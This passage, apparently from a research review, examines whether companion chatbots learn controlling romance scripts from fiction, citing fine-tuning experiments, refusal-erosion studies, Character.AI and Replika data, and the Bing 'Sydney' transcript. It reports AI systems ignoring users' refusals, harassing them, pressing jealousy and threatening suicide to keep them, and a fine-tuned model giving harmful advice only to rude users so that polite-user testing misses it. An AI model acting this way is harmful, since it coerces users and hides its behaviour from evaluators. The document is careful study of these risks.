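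These models were small, and choosing between two written options is very different from weeks of conversation. The study is also about AIs, while the lovers in romance are usually human.

### Whether habits pass from human characters

The experiment closest to the romance question uses stories without AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In 100 of them (1.7 percent), the person asking turns rude, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In the rest, everyone is polite and the advice is good.

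The researchers then had another model play users with new problems, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it, and never to polite users. A copy trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9 percent of the time.

This is much more like a relationship script than an odd name is, because the model had learned how one person responds to another and applied that pattern to new situations in different words. The result also suggests how a test could miss such a script. Someone who checked the model only with polite users would have found nothing, just as someone who never mentions an evening out might never see a companion's jealousy.

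Another experiment tested the effect of narration, which romance writers use heavily. In 4,000 stories, a helper gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narrator described body language that hinted at pleasure or dislike. The characters never stated a preference. The researchers fine-tuned another model, Kimi-K2.6, on these stories and asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66 percent of the time after stories hinting at pleasure, 16 percent after stories hinting at dislike, and 43 percent after neutral ones.

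So a model can pick up an attitude that exists only in the narration and then act on it. In a romance, the hero's words are often harmless while the narration reveals his jealousy, for example by describing how his jaw clenches when he sees the heroine with another man.

A model is more likely to copy characters it resembles. To test this, the researchers gave different habits to two kinds of character. When someone told them not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows, or the other way around. Like the names in AI Dungeon, these habits made it possible to trace the model's behavior to its source. The assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of ordinary chats and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 percent. When a prompt told the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

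The model had therefore learned both habits, and the prompt determined which one appeared. The probability account predicts this, with characters in place of genres. A plain assistant should pick up little from a brooding crime boss. A companion told to be an intense, devoted boyfriend resembles him more, so it should pick up more, including habits that the instructions never mention. Both might pick up bad habits from an attentive, polite hero who quietly makes all the decisions.

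The assistant also picked up habits from a character that resembled it only loosely. When the rival character was polite but asked for help, the assistant adopted that character's habit about 20 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the helper's. A companion chatbot might therefore also learn some of the heroine's behavior, such as giving in after an argument.

Real novels would probably have weaker effects. The stories in these experiments were synthetic, only 500 to 1,000 words long, and had almost no plot. Each set also repeated the same habit hundreds or thousands of times. In most of the experiments, the model learned to write the stories as an assistant answering a request, which may have linked them to the assistant's role. But the preference for similar characters largely reappeared in a base model trained on the stories as plain text.

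### Romantic partners and villains

A model's reaction to abuse is easier to test than its tendency to commit it. In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) told five versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 to act as the user's husband, wife, boyfriend, girlfriend or partner. They gave the models situations from a published inventory of abusive behavior and a domestic-violence charity's list of controlling behavior. In most of the situations, the user mistreats the companion, as in "I tried to keep you from doing something you wanted to do."

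In one experiment, the models named the emotion they associated with each situation. Given a list of emotions that included jealousy, the largest Llama 3 model chose anger for abusive situations more often when playing a husband or boyfriend than when playing a wife or girlfriend. Overall, though, the researchers found no significant evidence that the personas made the emotions the models chose more stereotyped.

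In another test, the models had to say whether a situation was abusive or controlling, sometimes after the user had suggested the right or wrong answer. The test compared how much the suggestion changed a model's accuracy with and without a persona. The Llama 3 models were easier to sway in a romantic role, especially when they played husbands or boyfriends and judged controlling situations. The Llama 2 models were harder to sway in a romantic role, and one of them left almost 90 percent of the questions about abuse unanswered.

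Grogan and colleagues show that a few words about a relationship can change how a model judges control. A boyfriend persona that agrees too readily that checking someone's phone is fine might also go along with a user who wants a controlling partner. The experiments did not test whether any of the personas tried to control the user. Because all the models had their original training, the experiments also cannot separate the effect of romance fiction from that of anything else. The researchers ran most prompts only about three times.

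Role-play training has a clearer effect on safety. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), Zhao, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned 95 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on a different character's lines. The original model refused 98.5 percent of a standard set of harmful requests, while the copies refused 74.8 percent on average.

Refusal rates depended heavily on the character. The copy trained as Queen Catherine still refused 94 percent of the requests, while the one trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5 percent. The copy trained as Gaston, the suitor in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast* who tries to force the heroine to marry him, refused 44.7 percent. Every copy went through the same fine-tuning process, so fine-tuning alone cannot explain these differences.

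Gaston's score measures refusals to help with crimes, not respect for a partner's wishes, so it does not show that he would pester a user. The effect also depends on the model. In a comparison of ten characters, ordinary role-play training lowered refusals of the same requests by about 22 percentage points in Llama 3, 11 in Qwen2.5 and 6 in Gemma 2. A training method that kept each model close to its original behavior on the riskiest examples prevented most of the drop in refusals, with little or no damage to the role-play.

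Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares models trained on harmless human-written answers with models trained on their own answers to the same questions. The human-written answers made the models considerably more harmful, apparently because the content was new to them. Training a companion chatbot on gentle love stories might therefore weaken its safeguards too.

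Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that even training for social warmth made models more likely to produce harmful output. The effect was smaller when the training examples paired disagreeable users with warm replies that calmed them down. A companion chatbot trained to be warm only with pleasant users may have had few training examples of replies that are both warm and firm.

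These side effects may be hard to confine to one kind of conversation. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how far a personality that a model learns in one subject area spreads to another. For any pair of areas, the relationship was nearly the same across model families and sizes. When fine-tuning changed all of a model's layers, adjusting the training settings generally could not reduce the spread without also reducing what the model learned. A developer who wants a possessive hero in love scenes but not in conversations about the user's friends would need to do more than choose milder training settings.

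### The case for safety training and the prompt

Many people who build chatbots would object that a companion's behavior depends mainly on its prompt and the training it gets after pretraining. Every large model has probably learned from stories about murderers, yet chatbots rarely threaten to kill anyone. On this view, if a companion is possessive, the company trained or prompted it badly.

Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 percent of its answers were malicious. In *Story Imprinting*, a prompt alone could switch a model from one character's habit to another's. Tice and colleagues found that, after safety training, a model trained on extra stories of bad AIs behaved better than one trained on ordinary data. They suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away when a model has seen many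 examples of it.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison of models. Ten models played companions in 1,300 situations, with another model playing the user. On average, GPT-5.6 Luna behaved harmfully in 3.8 percent of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 43.2 percent. All ten models have almost certainly learned from a great deal of fiction, so exposure to fiction alone cannot explain this elevenfold difference. Later training probably explains much of it, although the models also differ in age, size and pretraining data.

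The probability account shows how this could work, again with invented numbers. If safety training lowered the share of possessive replies within romance from 30 percent to 3 percent, the chance of one in the companion scene would fall from 24 percent to under 3 percent. If a prompt instead made the scene look less like a romance, reducing the weight on romance from 0.8 to 0.2, the chance would fall to about 7 percent.

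Safety training seems to cover relationships less well than other subjects. The five safest models in the test by Liao and colleagues had an average harm rate of 9.5 percent for disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, compared with 6.4 percent for the other categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest overall, failed 27 percent of the infidelity tests.

Harm also became more common in longer conversations, rising from 9.8 percent with one reply to 28.1 percent with seven. Longer conversations give a model more chances to produce harm, so the increase doesn't show that the models became more absorbed in their characters. If each reply independently carried a 9.8 percent risk, about half of the seven-reply conversations would include harm, which is more than the test found. The simulated users had instructions to press for the harmful behavior, so the test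 measures how well a companion resists pressure more than how often it becomes controlling unprompted.

Corrective training can also leave much of the unwanted behavior in place. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on three collections of stories and used a classifier to measure how often its continuations described behavior that breaks social norms. Further training against such behavior reduced the rate from 64 to 26 percent for the first collection, from 81 to 59 percent for the second, and from 35 to 15 percent for the third. The second model's rate after correction was still higher than the third model's rate before it.

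Whether the objection holds may depend on the order of training. A general-purpose chatbot gets its safety training after it has learned from fiction. A companion company that fine-tunes a finished model on role-play reverses that order, and the results of Zhao and colleagues show how much less safe this can make the model. The objection is therefore strongest for a careful company that uses a recent model with a suitable prompt, and weakest for one that adds its own role-play data without further safety training.

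### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on romance fiction and then measured whether it behaves in a controlling way toward users. *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024) trained RoBERTa on 19 million passages of fan fiction from works with content warnings. RoBERTa cannot hold a conversation, but researchers could run the missing experiment by training a chat model on a similar collection.

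A good experiment would compare several sets of text of equal length, matched as closely as possible in style, amount of dialogue and sexual content. People would have to read the stories to check them, since a tag such as "abuse" does not show whether a story portrays the abuser or the victim sympathetically.

| Comparison text | What a difference from possessive romance would show |
|---|---|
| Romance with respectful partners | The effect of possessiveness, apart from romance in general |
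| Stories in which the possessive partner is the villain | The effect of rewarding him with love |
| Adventure or crime fiction | The effect of love stories, apart from drama in general |
| Human-written nonfiction | The effect of fiction, apart from training on any new text |

The procedure could be as follows:

1. Researchers train copies of one base model on each set, with the same settings and number of tokens. They repeat every run several times with different random starting points, because two runs on the same text can turn out differently.
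2. They give all the copies identical instruction and safety training. In a second version of the experiment, they add the stories after the safety training, as a companion company might.
3. They give each copy two neutral roles. One is a plain assistant, and the other is "Sam, the user's partner," with no mention of jealousy or protectiveness.
4. They send every copy the same messages in the same order. The user mentions a party, a new coworker and a wish for an evening alone, turns down a suggestion, and finally ends the relationship. Fixed messages keep the user from steering the conversation.
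5. Trained coders read the conversations in random order without knowing which model wrote them. They mark threats, rules, surveillance and ignored refusals, and they separate a single opinion about a dress from a demand with consequences. At least two people code each conversation, so that the researchers can report how often they agree.

Researchers would mainly measure the share of conversations with at least one controlling reply. If the true shares were 2 and 4 percent, they would need about 1,100 conversations per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more to allow for variation between training runs.

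If the probability account is right, the model trained on possessive romance should be more controlling than the others when playing Sam, but about the same as them when acting as an assistant. If it became controlling in both roles, the stories would have changed its general character. If the difference appeared before safety training and vanished afterward, the objection about safety training would be right, at least for that model. If respectful romance had the same effect as possessive romance, the possessive hero would not be the cause.

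A romance experiment could avoid the cost of training models from scratch by starting at the last 1 percent of base-model training. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect by adding documents at that stage. Each model they trained from scratch took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and few university groups could afford a dozen such runs.

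## Evidence from character descriptions, chat logs and user reviews

The experiments show that a model can learn from stories how to treat people and apply it in new conversations. To see how companions behave outside the laboratory, researchers have collected millions of character descriptions, tens of thousands of screenshots and more than 150,000 app reviews. The main question about each finding is whether anyone asked for the behavior.

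### What users ask Character.AI to play

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) report the largest collection of character descriptions so far. Between April and August 2025, they downloaded the text that 337,863 Character.AI users had written to define 5,761,412 characters. Creators must write a name and a greeting, which opens every chat. They can also add a tagline, a short description and a longer definition.

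The team coded 2,468 English-language characters, including the 1,468 most popular by number of messages or upvotes and a random sample of 1,000 others. The median popular character had exchanged about 29 million messages with users, compared with 796 for the median character in the random sample.

| What the description contains | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user, or the prospect of one | 63% | 51% |
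| A clearly non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Organized crime | 8% | 3% |
| A character from an existing work | 39% | 57% |

Unhealthy attachment is the category closest to an abusive script. It covers jealous, possessive, controlling and manipulative characters, including one who "Never lets you leave the apartment." The other two categories are broader. A power imbalance may only mean that the character is the user's boss or a prince. The violence category includes violence toward anyone, as well as roles such as serial killer, so the 22 percent is not the share of characters who abuse the user.

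Some character descriptions set out most of an abusive storyline. In one from the random sample, the man is abusive and hates the user, who then "suddenly found a way to make him fall in love" with them. This is the romance plot in which a frightening hero softens for one woman, and the user takes the woman's role.

Unhealthy attachment was twice as common among the popular characters as in the random sample, partly because more of the popular characters were romantic. If every character with this trait was in an intimate relationship with the user, 29 percent of the intimate characters in the popular group had it, compared with 18 percent in the random sample. A general taste for romance therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. This doesn't prove that possessiveness made the characters popular, because older characters have had longer to collect messages and the site may promote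 some characters more than others.

Popular characters came from existing works less often than characters in the random sample, but they were more often possessive or violent. Their creators seem to have borrowed romance tropes rather than particular heroes. In NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, an article from the researchers' university, Kieserman says the characters generally seem more like fan fiction than a replacement for companionship. This supports the idea that fiction influences chatbots indirectly, when readers who enjoy possessive heroes write their own for themselves and others.

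Kieserman and colleagues stress that a description shows what its creator wanted, not what the chatbot did. They read no conversations with these characters, and they leave open whether a violent description always produces a violent chatbot. To check that the text reaches the model, they made 40 copies of one character, each with his age in one of four text fields, and asked every copy how old he was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one declined to answer. But repeating an age is much easier than staying possessive through a long conversation, and a user can steer a character away from his description.

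The sample also has gaps because the site's own list of characters, where the collection began, left out some popular ones, including impersonations of real people and characters from *Harry Potter*. The coders agreed well overall, but they found power imbalance harder to judge than unhealthy attachment, which they could often recognize from words such as "obsessive."

### When the model fills in the rest

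In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2026) found similar themes in an earlier, separate collection of 2.1 million greetings, which they gathered between July 2024 and January 2025. Recurring tropes included toxic relationships and arranged marriages. The greetings often portrayed the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other people in the scene.

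Lee and Joseph also found that only 33 percent of the characters had a long description and only 4 percent had a definition. The figure for definitions may be too low, since creators can hide them. Even so, many characters seem to consist of little more than a greeting. If the user owes money to a mafia boss in the greeting, the creator has supplied a situation but not what the boss does when the user asks to go home. The model has to generate that, and it can only draw on what it learned in training.

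A model may go far beyond a user's request, as in a Reddit post quoted in *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026). The poster's character had suddenly become sexually coercive and would not let the user leave his house. The poster, who had created the character, said the character would never have held women captive. "Is it because i put possessive as one of his traits??" the poster asked, wanting to know how to make him "healthily possessive."

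This case falls between requested and unrequested behavior, because the creator asked for possessiveness and the chatbot added captivity. In dark romance, a possessive man often does lock the heroine in, so the word "possessive" may have led the model to continue that kind of story. The model could also have learned the association from crime reports or leaflets about domestic abuse. The post does not include the full description or the conversation, either of which may have contained other cues.

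Researchers could test the effect of a single word in a character description by giving a model the same character many times, described as "possessive," "protective" or "devoted," and counting how often he confines the user for each word.

Chang and colleagues found this post in a collection of 1.38 million Reddit posts. They used word patterns to keep those in which people described their own romantic or sexual relationship with an AI. This left 3,292 posts by 2,817 people, written between 2017 and August 2025. Software sorted the posts by topic, and the researchers then named and grouped the topics.

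The group called "risky and undesired bot behavior" had 665 posts, or 20.2 percent. It includes complaints about companions that forgot a user's name or talked nonsense, so its size doesn't measure abuse. The odds that a post belonged to this group fell by about 41 percent a year. Companions may have become better behaved, or complaints about filters and updates may have taken up more of the discussion. The method also selected people who described a romance with an AI, so it probably missed many who only wanted a friend.

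### Romance that users did not want

App reviews are a better place to look for those people. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept 35,105 that software classed as negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment, and the researchers confirmed 800, or 2.3 percent of the negative reviews.

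They then sorted the 800 by what had happened. A review could fall into more than one category.

| What the review describes | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot persists in unwanted sexual behavior | 177 | 22.1% |
| It sends or requests unwanted photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| It makes a romantic or sexual approach, then offers a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings, downvotes or commands to stop don't work | 85 | 10.6% |
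| It turns sexual very early on | 79 | 9.9% |
| A role-play makes the user uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to tell | 317 | 39.6% |

The first category resembles the stories that present persistence as passion. One reviewer wrote that Replika tried to have sex "after I said no several times." Another told the companion about an existing relationship, and it replied that it would tie the user up. These accounts are short, come from angry customers and include no transcripts, but nothing in them suggests that the users had asked for a lover who ignores refusals.

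The evidence from the relationship settings is stronger. Replika let users choose whether the companion was a friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner. One reviewer had chosen "brother" specifically to prevent flirting, but the companion flirted even though both the user and the app's description of the relationship had ruled out romance. Some users who had chosen a romantic partner but had not requested force also complained, including one whose companion assaulted them in role-play.

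Kieserman and colleagues found similar complaints about Character.AI in 2,078 Reddit posts, which they analyzed alongside the descriptions. Some users said that chatbots started flirting in the middle of family role-play, and another said that a character immediately proposed marriage after one compliment. But complaints that the chatbots were not sexual enough were far more common, because Character.AI had tightened its filters.

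Unwanted romance is harder to interpret on Character.AI than on Replika because users often chat with characters they didn't write. Kieserman and colleagues found a character meant to be the user's father whose description emphasized how muscular and handsome he was. A user who chose him for family role-play could find his flirting unprompted, even though the creator's description had hinted at it. A researcher would have to see the description as well as the chat to call his behavior unrequested.

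### Sales and votes as rival causes

Some of the behavior that Replika's reviewers describe can be explained without fiction. One reviewer reported that at the seventh message the companion offered blurred lingerie pictures because it "missed me." The company designed the blurred pictures, and the subscription offer that typically followed, as product features.

The timing of the complaints also suggests that product decisions affected their number. Namvarpour and colleagues compared the monthly share of reviews containing complaints with a history of changes to the app. Replika's avatars began sending selfies around September 2022. Erotic selfies of male avatars followed in December, when complaints peaked at just under 3 percent of reviews. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023, although the restrictions may only have hidden the behavior without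 removing the model's tendency toward it.

An earlier rise in complaints fits the training-data account better. Complaints became more common after Replika began using GPT models in 2020, which probably reduced its reliance on replies written by people. The app also gained many new users during the pandemic. Growth alone would not raise the share of reviews that complain about harassment, but the new users may have expected something different from the app.

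Selling subscriptions cannot fully explain the advances, because some of the people who reported them had already paid for the sibling or mentor setting. Companies can still profit from keeping paying customers attached, but unwanted advances seem a poor way to keep someone who paid for a sibling or mentor.

Users' votes, which Replika's engineers used in training, are another possible cause. If people who enjoyed flirting voted most often, their votes would have made the model flirt more with everyone, including users who wanted a friend. This could also explain why some reviewers found that downvoting had no effect, since one person's votes would count for little among millions.

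### Control and harassment in Replika screenshots

Zhang and colleagues studied Reddit posts, many of which included screenshots and so gave more direct evidence than reviews. The posts came from 10,149 users of one Replika forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Human coders labeled 2,000 of the roughly 35,000 items and found harmful behavior in 454, or 22.7 percent. GPT-4o then labeled the rest, which brought the share for the whole collection to 29.3 percent. GPT-4o therefore probably labeled items as harmful more readily than the human coders did.

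Harassment and violence made up 34.3 percent of the harmful instances. Only part of this resembles an abusive partner:

- **Sexual misconduct (16.3 percent)** mostly means advances that continued after the user objected. It also covers sexual conversations involving minors and replies that make light of unethical sexual practices.
- **Antisocial behavior (10 percent)** includes role-played bank robberies and threats against humanity. Some users had handed Replika a virtual weapon to see what it would do.
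- **Physical aggression (8 percent)** includes violence against the user in role-play, but also replies that approve of hitting someone else.

Control was much rarer, at 6.2 percent of the harmful instances, or 1.8 percent of the whole collection. One companion said, "I'll do anything to make you stay with me." That line could come from the possessive heroes of romance fiction or from a company's wish to keep its customers.

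Replika ignored or dismissed its users about twice as often as it controlled them. When one user said that their daughter had been bullied, the chatbot replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. Romance fiction is an unlikely source for such replies, because its possessive heroes pay too much attention to the people they love. A more plausible cause is a weak model losing track of the conversation, especially as Replika's engineers at one point limited its input to about 100 tokens.

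The percentages for control and harassment combine cases that the chatbot started with cases that the user started, so they do not measure how much of the behavior was unrequested. The definition of sexual misconduct comes closest to identifying unrequested behavior, because many of those cases include a user's explicit objection. An objection shows that the user wanted the behavior to stop, but the user may still have started the role-play.

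### Who turns harmful first

In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether users or chatbots start harmful exchanges. They gathered more than 30,000 screenshots posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about Chai, Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. They used a vision model to transcribe the screenshots and OpenAI's moderation tool to score each message for harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. About 27 percent of the dialogues had at least one message that scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

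For each category, the researchers recorded the turn at which the user's or the chatbot's messages first passed that threshold. This table adds up their counts for the second, third and fourth turns.

| Category | User, turn 1 | Chatbot, turn 1 | User, turns 2–4 | Chatbot, turns 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,120 | 1,660 |
| Sexual content | 674 | 383 | 594 | 879 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 814 | 1,286 |
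| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 116 | 56 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges. Their counts support this for self-harm, but for the other categories they support it only at the first turn. Over all four turns, chatbots had higher counts than users for harassment (2,339 to 1,947) and violence (1,909 to 1,476), and the counts for sexual content were almost equal.

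The counts do not show that chatbots are usually to blame, either. The paper does not make clear whether one dialogue can be counted for both the user and the chatbot. If it can, many of the chatbots' later entries may be replies to something the user had just written. The first turn is also only the first message in the screenshot. Screenshots averaged between five and six turns, and whoever took them chose where to begin.

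Chatbots also tended to follow the user's lead, playing along with roughly 60 to 70 percent of users' sexual and violent messages and about 45 percent of the harassing ones. These percentages are rough because they rely on classifications by GPT-4.1, which matched human coders on only 61 percent of a test sample. A companion that mirrors its user may become hostile toward a hostile user without having learned any relationship script.

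These counts are a poor measure of jealousy or control, because the moderation tool is designed to detect explicit language. A message like "Stay home with me tonight" would probably score close to zero. The table also combines all the apps. Separate counts for Chai would have been useful, since its developers had built its chatbots on a model trained on novels and erotica.

### How posting and reviewing distort the picture

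People rarely post screenshots of ordinary conversations, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection over-represents extreme exchanges. They also found that forum members often rewarded these exchanges with jokes, and that humor was the largest theme in replies to harmful posts. A user who wants upvotes therefore has a reason to provoke the chatbot and crop the provocation out of the screenshot.

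Users' preference for posting odd material can greatly distort the numbers. Suppose that 1 percent of chats include a jealous reply, and that users post one in 50 of those chats but only one in 1,000 of the others. Jealous chats would then make up about 17 percent of the posts. These rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so a percentage from a forum cannot be converted into a rate for ordinary use.

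Reviews have a different bias, because a person who asked for a jealous boyfriend and got one has no reason to complain about him. Negative reviews therefore mostly describe behavior that users didn't request, whereas character descriptions contain only requests. The 18 percent of popular characters with unhealthy attachment and the 2.3 percent of negative reviews about harassment count different things on different apps, so comparing them doesn't show that most possessive behavior is requested.

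A better estimate would need complete conversations from a random sample of users, along with the character descriptions and the company's instructions. Annotators could then mark each controlling reply as requested, partly requested or unrequested. Companies have this material, and researchers could also ask users to donate it, as PygmalionAI did to collect role-play logs.

### Users' own theories

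Kieserman and colleagues report that one Reddit user, discussing chatbots that flirted during family role-play, speculated that Character.AI's models had learned from dubcon (dubious consent) fan fiction. Other users blamed the characters' creators or the person chatting. Several thought the chatbots learned from other people's conversations. A Replika reviewer similarly wrote that if the app learns from its dialogues, people had turned it into "a big pervert."

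These theories come from people who can see a chatbot's replies but not its training data. A chatbot's resemblance to fan fiction may also come from the character's description or the user's own writing.

The theories make different predictions. If dubcon stories are the source, coercive replies should often have the features of that genre, such as a narrator who describes the user's body responding while the user says no. A chatbot simply repeating a sexual request would be weaker evidence. If other users' chats are the source, the behavior should change after a company retrains its model on new conversations. Researchers could look for the first pattern in donated logs, but to test the second they would need to know when the company retrained its model.

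## Individual transcripts, interviews and legal complaints

Reddit posts and app reviews usually leave out the start of a conversation, the character's description or both. A few cases include more background, so readers can check which suspected causes were absent.

### A search assistant that declared its love

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes a two-hour conversation on Valentine's Day in which the chatbot told Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him, that he did not love his wife and that he should leave her. The newspaper published the whole transcript, so readers can see everything Roose wrote.

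Microsoft offered the chatbot as a search assistant and had no obvious reason to train it as a companion. Nobody had written a romantic character for it. Users had already extracted its hidden instructions and posted them online. In the transcript, the chatbot describes these as rules that help it to be "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging" and to stay on topic. An instruction to be engaging might encourage a lively tone, but it doesn't call for attacking the user's marriage.

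Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published a list of the texts used to train that model. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, but said the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. Roose thought the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his own questions might have made an unhinged reply more likely.

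The transcript supports the second guess more than Roose's article suggests. He wrote that the chatbot's declaration of love came "out of nowhere," and he never asked for romance. But he had asked it to explore its "shadow self," Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind people repress, and to be "as unfiltered as possible." When it asked to change the topic, he urged it "as a friend" to keep going, and it told him to respect its boundaries. They quarreled, apologized and agreed to be friends. He told it he trusted and liked it. When it offered him a secret, he asked for one it had never told anyone, and it replied that its name was really Sydney and it was in love with him.

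A quarrel, a reconciliation and a shared secret often lead to a love scene in fiction. A model continuing this conversation could therefore have assigned romance a high probability even though nobody had asked for it. Roose had also already persisted after a refusal, so the conversation contained an example of that behavior.

He then tried to change the subject five times. Four times, the chatbot brought the conversation back to love in its next reply. When he suggested movies, it said it wanted to watch romantic ones with him, and when he asked about programming languages, it said it regretted not knowing "the language of love." Only his request for help buying a rake got an ordinary answer, and two replies later the chatbot was declaring its love again.

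The chatbot's replies to Roose resemble the script in which persistence counts as passion, but many of them simply reversed what he had just written. When he described a "lovely" Valentine's dinner, it called the dinner "boring", and when he promised that he was not in love with it, it promised that he was. It also contradicted people about matters that had nothing to do with love. In an exchange that Willison quoted, it confirmed that the date was February 12, 2023, and then insisted that the year was 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that it told testers to "change their attitude" when they tried to correct this mistake. Some of what reads as a stalker's refusal to accept "no" may therefore have been a general habit of contradiction. Each contradiction also became part of the text that the model was continuing, which could have strengthened the habit.

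The case shows that a model can act out much of an abusive script without a romantic character description or any known companion training. The replies can't show whether the model learned the script from romance novels, science fiction or real people's messages, because they contain nothing as distinctive as "svelk", the name for dark elves that helped trace AI Dungeon's output to particular stories.

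Rerunning the conversation without the quarrel or the secret would have tested how much they mattered. But even at the time, Ben Thompson wrote in his newsletter Stratechery that he could not reproduce other users' exchanges with Bing simply by repeating their prompts. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Roose later wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that Microsoft's new guardrails had neutralized the outbursts. Microsoft did not have time to pretrain a new model before it imposed the limit, so controls added after pretraining can apparently suppress such behavior whatever its source.

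### A lover from an unread book

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One was the woman whose Character.AI companion told her to change her dress and later threatened suicide when she tried to leave. Among other insults, he told her, "You look like an idiot." Once, when she was describing the two of them having dinner, he turned the scene sexual. When she told him to stop, he apologized and then started again.

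She had not read the book the character came from, so she could not have been steering him toward its plot. The user who created him may have described him as possessive but could not have known about her dress or her party. The book influenced the conversation through the character, and the model generated what such a man would do in her situation.

The character's jealousy could have come from the creator's description, from many other stories about possessive lovers, or from what the model had learned about him specifically. In the last case, his name alone might have been enough to produce it. A researcher who had the description could help separate these explanations by testing the description under a different name, and then the original name with no description. Chen and Hiniker do not identify the book, print the description, or make clear whether the lines about the dress and suicide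 come from the woman's excerpts or from her memory.

Another 21-year-old woman had a Character.AI companion that acted jealous of her real boyfriend. It asked her, "Oh, why do you have another man?" When she visited her boyfriend's city, the companion sent phone notifications asking why she was with someone else and telling her, "I could be better." Chen and Hiniker mention no book and no request for jealousy, so this looks more like unrequested behavior than the case about the dress does.

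She found that the companion responded a little better when she called her boyfriend "my boy best friend." The word "boyfriend" may have been a cue, since a second man in a love story is usually a rival. But a model could also learn that association from advice forums and private messages, where people write about rivals too.

The notifications point to a different cause. Even if the model supplied the jealous wording, the company chose to message users who are away, which helps bring them back. This woman shared no chat excerpts, so the evidence is her recollection, and the companion's description might have explained his behavior.

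Six of the 16 participants had dated only general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok. One told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" when he was busy or his life improved. The reply was needy rather than controlling, but it turned an ordinary complaint about schoolwork into a worry about abandonment. He may have given ChatGPT a persona, or their earlier conversations may have established one.

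### An assistant that calls itself possessive

In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026), a magazine interview published in July, a customized version of Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, described itself as "possessive, protective, devoted," as well as playful and confident. Its human partner, a 44-year-old married woman, calls it Teddy. She first used AI for tasks such as calculating the calories in her dogs' food. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait.

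This description lists "possessive" among attractive qualities, as a description of a romance hero might, whereas an advice column would usually treat it as a warning. That makes romance fiction a somewhat more plausible influence than it would be for an ordinary expression of jealousy. Still, the woman had shaped Teddy over months of conversation, and the word could have come from her. Tait does not give Teddy's instructions or the conversations in which the personality developed.

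A chatbot's description of itself is also weak evidence of how it behaves. The woman pasted Tait's questions into the chat, and Teddy's answers about her praised her bravery and described her growing self-esteem. To find out whether Teddy was controlling, a researcher would have to see how it responded when the woman made plans with her husband or refused a request.

### What the complaints allege about training data

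Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents that researchers never see. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing her, calls the case the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*).

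Most of the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) concerns design, including chatbots that insist they are real people, weak filters and marketing to children. It also makes several allegations about training data, some supported by more evidence than others.

| Allegation | Support in the complaint | Bearing on fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI trained on data known for toxic conversations and sexual material | News articles about Books3, an image dataset and technology companies' data collection | Books3 includes novels, but nothing cited shows that Character.AI used it |
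| Training data influences replies more than a character's description does | Tests in which three characters broke their own rules | The influence could come from any kind of text |
| Character.AI trained on users' chats, including abusive chats with minors | The company's earlier account of a "closed-loop strategy" that returned usage data to training | Concerns role-play logs, not novels |

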